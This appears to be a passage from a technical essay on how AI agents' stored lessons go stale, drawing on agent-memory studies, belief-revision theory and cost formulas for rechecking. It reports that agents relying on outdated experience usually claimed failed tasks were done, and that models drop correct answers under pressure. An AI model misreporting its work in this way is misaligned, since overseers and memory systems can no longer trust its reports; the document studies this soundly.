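Ten tasks are too few to confirm a modest improvement. If a lesson has no effect, each task whose result changes is equally likely to get better or worse. When five results change, the probability that all five improve by luck is 1/32, or about 3%. That is low enough to pass a test at the 5% significance level, but four improvements out of four changes would not pass. The lesson that fixes 16% of tasks and breaks 6% would pass this test only about one time in a hundred.

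Ten tasks are also weak evidence of safety. A lesson that breaks none of them could still break up to about a quarter of similar tasks, because a lesson that breaks 26% of tasks has about a 5% chance of breaking none in ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

A small test is more useful for answering a narrow question. The developer can pick one task to which the lesson clearly applies and run it five times with the lesson and five times without it. If all five runs with the lesson succeed and all five without it fail, the difference is unlikely to be luck, although the result covers only that task. Five successes in ten runs would split this way with a probability of 1 in 252 if the lesson had no effect. Measuring how much input the agent reads can also reveal an effect sooner than counting successes. Among 43 edits that Zhou and colleagues examined, nine clearly changed the amount of input read, but only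 one clearly changed the success rate.

Often the developer can test the lesson's claim directly. Three 90-day exports on ordinary Mondays, rather than hundreds of reports, would nearly settle whether the sales agent's long exports fail. If the system has a fixed limit, all three should fail. If the cause is a server fault that occurs independently on one Monday in twenty, the probability that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

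## Noticing that a lesson no longer holds

A lesson can pass every admission test and become wrong later. Suppose the sales system really does have a 30-day limit. Three long exports fail in the test, and the company rightly admits the lesson. A year later the vendor moves to faster servers and removes the limit. The lesson is now stale, meaning it was right when the agent learned it but has become wrong because the world changed. The agent keeps splitting long exports into short ones, which still go through, so nothing in the Monday reports shows that the limit is gone.

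A lesson that recommends an action might seem easier to catch, because an outdated action ought to fail. Often it fails without any sign.

### Services that accept an outdated request

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. On one people-search service, a search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 results, but the same search with "vice_president" returned none. When the researchers wrote the company-size range in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no range. All of these replies, including the one with no results, carried a success code.

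Bad requests were more likely to produce an error when the vendor had published the rule in a form that software can check. All 111 requests that broke such a rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule published only in prose failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked requests before passing them on. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. Four of the five services tested with an unrecognised field name ignored it, so an agent that keeps using a field's old name after the vendor has renamed it may never get an error.

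Agents seldom work out what happened. The agent tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts found anything.

### When experience is worse than none

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured in *Experience Rot* how such silent changes affect an agent that has used a tool before. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The researchers found both conventions among the interfaces for Todoist, a real task manager.

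The agent first has up to ten attempts to complete a task on one version. It then gets a similar task on the same version (valid experience) or on the other version (out-of-date experience). A third group gets only the final task. The service replies "accepted" to outdated requests as well as correct ones, but the agent can search the current documentation or look at what the service has stored. A program checks the stored result. The researchers ran 12,624 of these episodes with six models and excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

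| What the agent could find out | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Only the documentation lists the current fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The tool's definition also lists them | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation explains what the number means | 88% | 100% | 42% |

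Valid experience helped most in the first row. Without experience, agents had to guess what the numbers meant, and they often guessed right because one of the two versions matched their usual assumption. With out-of-date experience, every agent's first request used the old meaning. This was understandable, since the user had stated that meaning in the earlier task and nothing in the new task suggested a change. The errors in the third row are harder to excuse, because the definition in front of the agent listed "guests" and in most runs the agent still used the old name or value.

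Experience seems to stop agents from checking. Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first request in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where it explained a number. Agents with experience, valid or not, did so in at most 6% of runs. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

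When agents with out-of-date experience failed a task, they also usually reported that it was done. This happened in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of those with incomplete documentation. A memory system that relies on the agent's report would therefore store these runs as further support for the outdated lesson.

Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded less often the more earlier tasks they had done. Their success rate was 46% after one task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Software that ranks lessons by how often they have worked may therefore rank highest the ones the agent is least likely to question.

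In these tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Most memory systems store notes instead, and out-of-date notes did less damage. Xu and colleagues also gave agents final tasks that depended on information from the earlier task, and compared ways of storing that information. Out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 27 when it was in a memory file, 20 when the software retrieved parts of that file, and 30 when the agent had saved a script. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs, but the researchers didn't test whether that explains the difference.

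### Histories written by researchers

Many studies of memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. To see whether this matters, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent makes a correct request and then checks the stored result. Success with out-of-date experience rose from 46% to 88%. Agents copied the check along with the request, and 84% checked the result of their first request, compared with 30% after a task the agents had done themselves. When the researchers removed the check from the written history, success was 58%.

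A study that uses tidy histories can therefore miss most of the problem. The same result suggests an easy precaution, which is to include the check in the record or skill that the agent will copy. The researchers didn't test this on stored skills.

### What the remedies achieve

Xu and colleagues tried several additions for agents whose conversation contained out-of-date experience. For comparison, an agent with valid experience needs about three model calls per task.

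| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the general instructions | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
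| Documentation itself, in the general instructions | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
| Documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
| Service returns the stored result after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The update notice barely helped, even though it gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation. The placement of the instruction to read the documentation mattered far more. When it was in their general instructions, agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, perhaps because they thought they already knew the answer. When the same sentence was next to the request, every agent searched. But searching doesn't help if the documentation doesn't contain the answer, as the 25% shows.

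Read-back doesn't have that weakness, because the agent checks what its request did. Agents still made the outdated request first and then repaired it. With no added instruction, a typed tool definition and complete documentation, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that used the old form without reading back the result failed. Seeing the result isn't always enough, though. When the service returned the stored result without the agent requesting it, 77 runs still failed, and in 59 of them the agent had received the wrong result and made no further change.

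The 6.5 calls include repairing the mistake, so a read-back that finds nothing wrong should take fewer. Reading the documentation also adds work, even when the experience is valid. In that case, the instruction next to the request raised model calls from 2.9 to about 3.6 and input by 40%, with no gain in success.

If the documentation is short and complete, a developer can attach it to the request, which took the fewest calls of any remedy. If the documentation may have gaps, read-back is safer. But read-back happens after the action, so an agent needs to check before it sends an email or makes a payment. Read-back also can't show that the sales agent's lesson is out of date, because the joined export can still be correct after the limit is gone.

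### Results on stronger models

The six models in *Experience Rot* were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, most of them small or fast. With incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, while the other four scored between 0% and 2%, so the 23% average shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any particular model. Checking matters a great deal, because Qwen3.8-Flash used the old meaning like the rest but read back the result every time.

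Evidence on stronger models comes from different tests. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of tools that do the same job and changed which group worked without warning. Failed calls returned a failure message, unlike in *Experience Rot*. GPT-5.5 usually found the working group but also kept calling the broken ones. Ye's score multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. When agents were told to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but two weaker models barely improved. So a strong model can adapt when it sees the failure and is told how to respond, but this test doesn't show what it would do if a failed call returned "accepted".

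*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents used commands that a change had made invalid. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Memory reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's count to 0.44 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. Newer and larger models still seem to have this problem, although no result here shows how large the effect in *Experience Rot* would be for them.

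### When news of the change is already in memory

Sometimes the agent has received the information that makes a lesson stale, but nobody has connected the two. For example, the vendor may announce a move to new servers without mentioning the exports that the lesson is about.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether a model still relies on outdated information, using 400 scenarios about a user's life. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. In separate prompts, the researchers ask the model whether the user still cycles, ask for something that assumes the user does, such as a bike maintenance plan, and ask for a neutral commute plan.

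The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a suitable answer 55.2% of the time. When the old and new information concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly. It acted on the change in 71% of neutral requests, but when a request contained a false assumption, it rejected the assumption in only 30% of cases. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%. The models date from early 2026 and the scenarios concern personal facts, so the percentages may not apply to lessons about work. Still, the results suggest that testing a memory system with direct questions can miss failures to act on a change. An agent might correctly answer that the export limit is gone and still split the export when asked for "the usual split export".

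Chao and colleagues then built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for affected memories as soon as new information arrives. It marks each one as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the old model GPT-4o-mini. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. On neutral requests, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

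Outdated versions should be kept on file but not shown to the agent; adding the new version beside the old one is not enough. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A search by similarity put an outdated version first in 53% of queries, since both versions match the question equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of queries, but the old version was still in the model's input, and one of the two models tested answered worse than it had without the sorting. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every query, but only one also passed on outdated versions. When the models were not shown dates, that difference alone changed their accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

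### Checking a lesson's assumptions in advance

Software can also look for changes before a task begins. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which extracts the outside conditions each skill relies on, such as a package version or a web address, and checks whether they still hold. It ignores values that the skill only mentions, which helps it avoid false alarms. A simpler monitor that checked every value raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed.

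Even with the best model and a list of what had changed, SkillGuard found only 76% of changes. In a live scan of 49 skills without such a list, it flagged 12 of the 22 stale ones. It also flagged two that the researchers had labelled as current but later decided were stale. The sales agent's lesson can be checked this way only if the vendor publishes the limit, in which case the check would be easy.

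Agents can make mistakes when updating their lessons even if they know exactly what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents a set of skills for a software project and the complete list of code changes in its next release. The agents had to remove or revise the outdated lines and leave the rest alone. On a score that combines how many outdated lines an agent caught with how many of its edits were warranted, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 69.7% and the weakest 29.9%. GPT-5.4 caught the most outdated lines, about 75%, but it also edited many lines that the release had not affected. The study used releases known to make some skills stale, so it measures how hard updating is, not how often it is needed.

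### Which lessons to check first

An agent with hundreds of lessons can't check them all before each task. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which memories agents check when they can check only a few. The agent inherits six one-line memories and may look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory prohibits a certain discount, but a newer record has withdrawn the prohibition. An agent that looks up this memory's source also sees the newer record.

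Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used one of their two checks to look up the relevant memory in only about a fifth of episodes, although picking two memories at random would have reached it a third of the time. They followed the prohibition in 77.3% of the episodes where it had been withdrawn. When the software used one of the two checks to look up that memory, decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern, with a somewhat smaller gain.

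A later experiment varied how many checks agents could make. They checked the prohibition in 17.0% of episodes when allowed two checks and 88.7% when allowed four, so they give it low priority rather than avoiding it altogether, perhaps because a firm rule looks settled.

Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory didn't measurably help, which fits the weak effect of update notices in *Experience Rot*. Adding one sentence that told the agent to prefer memories stating a limit on an option it was considering did help. With two checks, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. This probably overstates the benefit, because the store had only three such memories and the stale one ruled out the most tempting option. In a store with fifty prohibitions, the same sentence would leave the agent with far too many candidates. It is still a sensible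 starting point, because ordinary work rarely exposes a bad prohibition, though it can expose a bad recommendation.

### How often to check again

The best interval between checks depends on what a check costs and what a stale lesson costs. Let

- c be the cost of one check,
- h the chance, at each use, that the lesson has just become wrong,
- L the loss each time the agent uses a wrong lesson, and
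- k the number of uses between checks.

Checking costs c/k per use. The chance that the lesson becomes wrong during an interval is about hk. If it does, the change comes halfway through on average, so the agent uses the wrong lesson about k/2 times and loses Lk/2. The expected loss per interval is hk × Lk/2, which is hLk/2 per use. The total cost per use is therefore

C(k) = c/k + hLk/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the slope, −c/k² + hL/2, is zero, which gives

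k = √(2c / (hL)).

With c = 1, h = 0.001 and L = 50, k = √40, or about 6.3, so the agent should check about every sixth use. The expected loss is then about 0.32 per use, compared with about 1 if it checks every time and about 1.27 if it checks every fiftieth time.

h is usually a guess, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong one. If the lesson changes four times as often as the developer believes, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. A vendor's release history is a better basis for estimating h than the agent's own records, which may not show that anything changed.

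The formula assumes that changes are rare and equally likely at every use, and that each wrong use does the same harm. It also assumes that only a check can reveal the error, and that a check always finds a stale lesson, which is then fixed immediately. In practice, changes tend to come with new releases, so a known release should trigger a check even if none is scheduled. The harm can also grow if errors enter the memory and affect other work.

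Imperfect checks call for a shorter interval. If each check finds a stale lesson with probability d, the agent goes through an average of (1 − d)/d further intervals before it finds out, and the best interval becomes

k = √(c / (hL(1/d − 1/2))).

With d = 0.55, the share of stale skills that SkillGuard found in its live scan, the answer falls from about six uses to about four. But this assumes that each check has an independent chance of detecting the change. A monitor that can't detect a certain kind of change will miss it no matter how often it checks.

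### Trying the task without the lesson

The most direct way to check a lesson that warns against an action is to try the action when failure would do little harm. Otherwise the warning can last indefinitely because of the hot stove effect, in which avoiding an action prevents the agent from getting new evidence about it. The trial should follow a schedule rather than the agent's judgment, since an agent that believes the warning will seldom think a trial is worthwhile.

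A long export suits a trial because it only reads data, and a failure wastes only a few minutes. On the chosen Monday, the software hides the lesson and the agent requests all 90 days, well before the report is due. If the export works, the agent also runs the short exports once and compares the files to see whether splitting has been dropping or duplicating orders. The record should mark the run as a trial so later readers don't mistake a failed export for carelessness.

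The agent can use the formula to schedule its trials. Suppose a failed trial wastes 4 minutes, the vendor changes the limit about once every two years (h ≈ 0.01 per Monday), and needless splitting wastes 8 minutes a week, including the occasional search for a missing day. Then k = √(8 / 0.08) = 10, so the agent should try a long export about every tenth Monday.

A one-day exemption or a temporary server fault can make a single trial misleading. After a success, the agent should try again on the next two Mondays instead of waiting ten weeks. After a failure, it should save the error message, which may show whether the server timed out or refused the request, and try once more later that day.

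Some warnings shouldn't be tested this way. An agent shouldn't submit an expense claim twice to find out whether the system still creates duplicates, or break a company rule to see whether anyone still enforces it. The developer can instead submit the claim twice in a test copy of the system, or ask the person responsible for the rule whether it still applies.

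## Deciding what to change when evidence contradicts a lesson

Suppose the scheduled trial works and the sales agent gets all 90 days in one file. The company now has evidence against the lesson about a 30-day limit. It can keep the lesson, narrow it, doubt it or drop it.

| What the evidence shows | What to do with the lesson | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something else caused the result | Keep it | A short export failed because the connection dropped |
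| The lesson holds only in some situations | Narrow it | The limit applies to orders but not to customer lists |
| The reason for believing it has gone | Doubt it | A log shows a server fault at the time of the original timeout |
| There is good evidence for the opposite | Drop it | Long exports work on several ordinary Mondays |

A doubted lesson stays on file and the software schedules a test of it, but the agent doesn't rely on it where a mistake would have serious consequences. One successful export isn't enough evidence to choose a row of this table, because a one-day exemption could have allowed it.

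### Evidence against a lesson and evidence against its support

Philosophers use the word "defeater" for information that removes the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the evidence for the belief, but it doesn't support the opposite belief. Pollock's example is an object that looks red under a red lamp. Because of the lamp, the object's appearance is no longer evidence that it is red, but the lamp doesn't suggest that the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too.

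Documentation of a 60-day limit would rebut the sales agent's lesson, because a 45-day export should then work. It would also give the correct limit, so the agent should replace the lesson and split its exports into two pieces instead of four. The log of the server fault undercuts the lesson. The fault would have broken the long export with or without a limit, so the timeout is no longer evidence of one.

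Bayes' rule shows how far the agent's confidence should fall. Suppose the chance that the system had such a limit was 5% before the timeout, and a fault breaks the export on one Monday in twenty. The timeout was certain if there was a limit and had a 5% chance if there wasn't. It therefore multiplied the odds of a limit by 20, from 5/95 to about 1.05, which is a probability of 51%. Once the log shows the fault, the timeout was certain with or without a limit, so the probability goes back to 5%.

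An undercut lesson returns to the probability it had without the discredited evidence. If the lesson rests on one record, this can weaken it nearly as much as a rebuttal would. If long exports had also failed on three other Mondays, losing one record would hardly matter.

A reason to doubt a lesson, called a defeater, can itself be defeated. *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2021) describes Pollock's rule that a conclusion stands if everything it rests on stands and everything that defeats it is itself defeated. For example, if the log that cast doubt on the timeout turns out to belong to a different server, the timeout supports the lesson again. The software should therefore store the reason for each doubt with the lesson, so that people know to remove the doubt if the reason fails.

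### Wrong all along, or overtaken by a change

If long exports now work reliably, either the lesson was never true or the vendor has removed a limit that used to exist. Theorists of belief change handle these two cases with different operations, following Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. Revision, in their narrow sense, corrects a mistaken belief about a world that has stayed the same, while update adjusts a belief to match a world that has changed.

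New evidence can support different conclusions depending on whether it reveals what was already true or reports a change. Suppose an agent knows that at least one of two export servers, A and B, has a limit, but not which. It then learns that A has none. If A never had one, B must have one. If an administrator has since removed A's limit, the agent can't tell whether B has one, because A may have been the only server with a limit.

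The two cases also need different repairs. If the lesson was wrong all along, the agent has been splitting exports for no reason. The company should check the old reports for missing days and recheck anything the agent inferred from the lesson. If the limit was real until March, the lesson needs an end date. The old records still correctly describe how the system worked before then, so only decisions made since March need checking.

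Release notes may show whether the lesson was wrong from the start or has become outdated. If they don't, the original evidence helps. A limit supported by three separate failures was probably real and has since been removed, whereas a lesson drawn from a single timeout was more likely wrong from the start.

When a lesson fails because the world has changed, other lessons may be outdated too. If a new release removed the export limit, it may also have renamed fields that other lessons mention. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes a system that, after an outdated fact has done harm, chooses whether to distrust only that fact or other stored facts as well. It learns which policy fits by comparing answers given with and without memory. It did better than either fixed policy in all 30 test settings, by 5.2 to 7.3 percentage points on the cases where the policies disagreed. So it seems unsafe to always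 distrust only the outdated fact, or to always distrust everything from the same vendor.

Deleting an old lesson doesn't supply the new one. *MemShift* (2026), a benchmark of memories that models derive from personal records, tried deleting all memories derived from the old version of a record before loading the new version. For one of the two kinds of change tested, this lowered the memory system Mem0's score for up-to-date answers by 8.5 points (95% interval 1.1 to 15.1).

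### Giving up as little as possible

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard formal account of belief change in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* calls it the dominant theory, and people know it by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows logically from its members. The theory has three operations:

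- Expansion, K + A, adds the belief A and its consequences without checking for contradictions.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A, along with enough other beliefs that A no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ A, adds A and keeps the whole set consistent.

Revision combines the other two:

K ∗ A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A.

The agent first gives up whatever implies that A is false, and then adds A.

Suppose the agent believes that the system rejects every export over 30 days and that it has just requested 90 days. It then learns that the export worked. To restore consistency, it can give up the limit or conclude that it typed a shorter range. Giving up both beliefs would go against AGM's principle of minimal change, because giving up one is enough. Logic alone doesn't determine which one, so AGM adds a ranking of beliefs by how readily the agent should give them up. Here the agent should give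 up the limit, because the limit is a guess from one timeout and the request is recorded in a log.

AGM theorists call this ranking "epistemic entrenchment". The ranking isn't itself a fault, but a bad one, such as one based on how often the agent has used each lesson, can entrench a mistaken lesson. A better ranking counts the independent pieces of outside evidence for each lesson.

Several objections to the theory matter for a working system. It requires a system to always accept new information, although a report that an export worked can be false if the file is cut short. It also requires a complete ranking, which nobody has for hundreds of lessons, and it doesn't determine how the ranking should change after each revision. Finally, it doesn't distinguish beliefs that have their own support from beliefs that merely follow from others, which truth maintenance systems were built to do.

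The most debated part is the recovery postulate. It requires an agent to regain all its original beliefs if it removes a belief and later puts it back. Suppose the agent gives up the belief that the system has any limit, and so also gives up the 30-day figure. A colleague later mentions that there is some limit. The postulate then requires the agent to believe the 30-day figure again, even though the colleague gave no number.

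AGM also can't represent degrees of belief, since a belief is either in the set or not. *Belief Memory* (2026) instead stores rival conclusions with probabilities. Its system had the best average score on both benchmarks it used. With this method, the sales agent would store "date limit, 51%" and "temporary fault, 49%" after the timeout, then adjust the probabilities after reading the log.

Minimal change is related to epistemic conservatism, the view that believing something gives a person some reason to keep believing it. One argument for this view is that someone who learned that E = mc² but has forgotten the evidence still seems justified in believing it. Critics reply that the order in which evidence arrived can't make a belief more likely to be true. In an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, a detective has equally good evidence against two suspects but heard the evidence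 against one of them, Lefty, first. It would be odd for the detective to conclude that Lefty did it. Defenders answer that holding a belief is no longer a reason to keep it once a rival belief has equally good support.

After the timeout, the sales agent was in the detective's position, with a limit and a fault about equally likely, and it kept the explanation it wrote down first. The argument from forgotten evidence is also weaker for an agent that can open the record behind each lesson. The remaining case for stability is practical. Every change takes work and can introduce a new error, so after one odd result an agent should usually check further before rewriting the lesson.

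### Finding the assumption that failed

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or something else it relied on is false. Similarly, when an agent uses a lesson to write a sales report and the report fails a check, the lesson may be false or may not apply to this task. The agent may also have misread the lesson, the sales system may have had a fault, or the check may be mistaken.

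It would often be wrong to assume that a failure came from the lesson. Nearly half of the new failures that Lee and colleagues traced had no link to memory. The share that came from a false memory item also varied between memory systems, from 31 of 101 failures with ExpeL to 15 of 78 with ReasoningBank.

The developer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the task succeeds when rerun unchanged, the failure was probably bad luck or a temporary fault. If it keeps failing, the developer can rerun it without the lesson. Another failure points to a different cause. If the task now succeeds, the lesson was false, badly worded or applied to the wrong task, and comparing the task with the lesson's stated conditions helps to show which. *EvoBelief* (2026) builds such a procedure into an agent that keeps a written model of how its environment works. When a prediction fails,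 the agent forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it with controlled experiments before changing the model.

Some assumptions take less time to check than others. If exactly one assumption is false and each check is reliable, the quickest approach on average is to divide each assumption's probability of being false by the time it takes to check, and start with the highest result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent typed the wrong dates (one minute to check), a 50% chance of a server fault (two minutes) and a 20% chance that the lesson is wrong (ten minutes). Checking in that order takes 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 minutes on average. Checking the lesson first, then the server, then the dates takes 11.9 minutes.

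Several assumptions can also be false at once, and an agent may correct only one of them. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a run in which the agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The update corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot, which remained through several more updates. Software that prompts the agent to check each stored claim separately should make such errors harder to miss.

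### Three failures in a row

Suppose another of the sales agent's lessons is to start the report at 7 a.m., because the warehouse's file of returned goods is ready by then. The file was ready on 45 of the first 50 Mondays, then late on the next three. That lowers the overall average only from 90% to 85%, so software that uses only this average would keep starting the report at 7 a.m.

The average hides the order of the results. Suppose the file is ready on 90% of Mondays while the lesson holds, and on 30% if the warehouse has moved to a later schedule. Three late files in a row then have a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001 if nothing has changed and 0.7³ = 0.343 if the schedule has. If the chance that the schedule had changed before these three Mondays was 1%, then

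odds that the lesson no longer holds = (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.343 / 0.001) ≈ 3.5,

or a probability of about 78%. The same calculation gives 7% after one late file and 33% after two. A fourth late file would bring it to 96%, and a punctual one would lower it to 54%.

The answer depends on the starting guess. If that were 0.1% instead of 1%, three late files would raise the probability to only 26%. The calculation also assumes that, given the schedule, each Monday's result is independent of the others. If the agent had tried three times on one morning during a single outage, the three failures would count as roughly one, and the probability would be nearer 7% than 78%.

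Leaving out a possible explanation can distort the result more than misjudging a probability. Suppose there was also a 2% chance that these Mondays fell during the warehouse's annual stocktake, when the file is late 95% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the probability of three late files gives 0.02 × 0.857 = 0.0171 for the stocktake, 0.01 × 0.343 = 0.0034 for a new schedule, and 0.97 × 0.001 = 0.0010 for bad luck. The probability of the stocktake is then about 80%, and that of the new schedule only 16%. If the stocktake is the cause, the lesson needs an exception for stocktakes, and an agent that dropped the lesson would start late for the rest of the year. Three late files are therefore a good reason to doubt the lesson and phone the warehouse, but not to delete the lesson.

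### Holding on and giving way

Models don't reliably follow any of this reasoning. They sometimes keep a memory that the evidence contradicts, and sometimes abandon a correct answer without being given any evidence against it.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice as memory. On 77 tasks chosen because memory affected their outcome, five models followed the advice at the first step 63% to 72% of the time. They completed 17% to 31% of those tasks, compared with 23% to 49% without memory. After wrong advice changed their actions, two of the models returned to their usual course in only 7% to 15% of cases. The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the harm, but wrong advice also lowered success by 9.5 to 26.0 points on 231 tasks the researchers built without this selection.

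When Chen, Bai and Yuille gave one model a general warning to verify its memory before acting, it regained 17.2 points with wrong advice but lost 11.0 points with good advice. On those figures, the warning improves the overall score only if more than 39% of the retrieved memories are wrong (11.0 / (11.0 + 17.2)). Trying each task without memory first, and adding good memory only after a failure, worked about as well as always showing the good memory (53.7% compared with 53.2%). But this approach works only if failures can be detected reliably and the task is safe to repeat.

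*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where verified facts conflict with something a user once said, such as which laptop is their favourite. One memory system retrieved both the facts and the user's statement every time for the small model Qwen3-8B, but the model still answered only 25.9% correctly. With the same system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.6% correctly, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Telling DeepSeek to be cautious about memory raised its score on these conflicts by 31.6 points when it had the full conversation, but lowered its score by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used memory.

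Direct corrections can fail as well. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small models maths problems with wrong figures, then corrected the figures one by one. In other tests, they revealed the details of a problem gradually. On problems the models could usually solve when given all the information at once, 70% to 90% of the errors came from their own earlier responses. The models stuck to bad responses about as closely as to good ones. Reinforcement learning on such conversations raised accuracy on the corrected problems by 5.5 to 15.3 points, so training can change this habit.

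It is harder to estimate how often agents correct themselves in ordinary work, because studies tend to select runs by their outcome. Two studies did this, so neither gives a fair estimate for all runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs. In 72% of them (68 runs), the agent received evidence against its error before the failure showed, but it acted on that evidence in only 7. Often it changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined successful runs in unfamiliar games, where models later corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about how a game works.

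Models also commonly abandon correct answers when contradicted. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that across 23 models, one wrong answer from another model reversed 11.2% of correct answers on a general knowledge test, and four unanimous wrong answers reversed 22.8%. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the share of correct answers overturned by a wrong hint attributed to a source such as an expert or a majority ranged from 10.1% for GPT-5.4 to 27.5% for Qwen3-32B. Models can overreact to real data too. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that chose successive batches of experiments inferred more from each new result than a rational learner would.

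Training a model to resist pressure can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models abandoned a right answer under pressure without evidence, and how often they corrected a wrong one when shown evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking test reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 points, but it also reduced justified ones by about 50 points. However, a model can resist false claims and still accept corrections. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often and also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 was about as resistant to false claims but accepted many more corrections. A developer therefore has to test both resistance to unsupported claims and acceptance of valid corrections before trusting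 a model to manage its own lessons.

Hedged lessons may be easier to correct than confident ones. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a wrong candidate answer and relevant but incomplete evidence. Among the responses that committed to an answer, 53.2% repeated the wrong one when it was presented confidently and 29.5% when it was hedged. So "The system may limit the date range" should be easier to correct than "exports fail unless the date range is under 30 days", though nobody has tested this on stored lessons.

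Sometimes the agent can't tell from the memory and the new evidence which is right, and it should ask somebody. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that the models it tested on such conflicts were weakest at seeking clarification. A developer can program the software to ask instead of leaving that decision to the model. For instance, after the third late file, the software could automatically message the warehouse to ask whether its schedule has changed.

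## Withdrawing a lesson and what was built on it

Suppose the company drops the sales agent's lesson about a 30-day export limit because of evidence in the server log. By then the agent has written a script that splits every export, advised the finance team to export one month at a time, and sent out a report made with the script. Deleting the lesson changes none of these. The agent will run the script again next Monday, because the script works without the lesson. A model that summarises the old records may also write the same lesson again.

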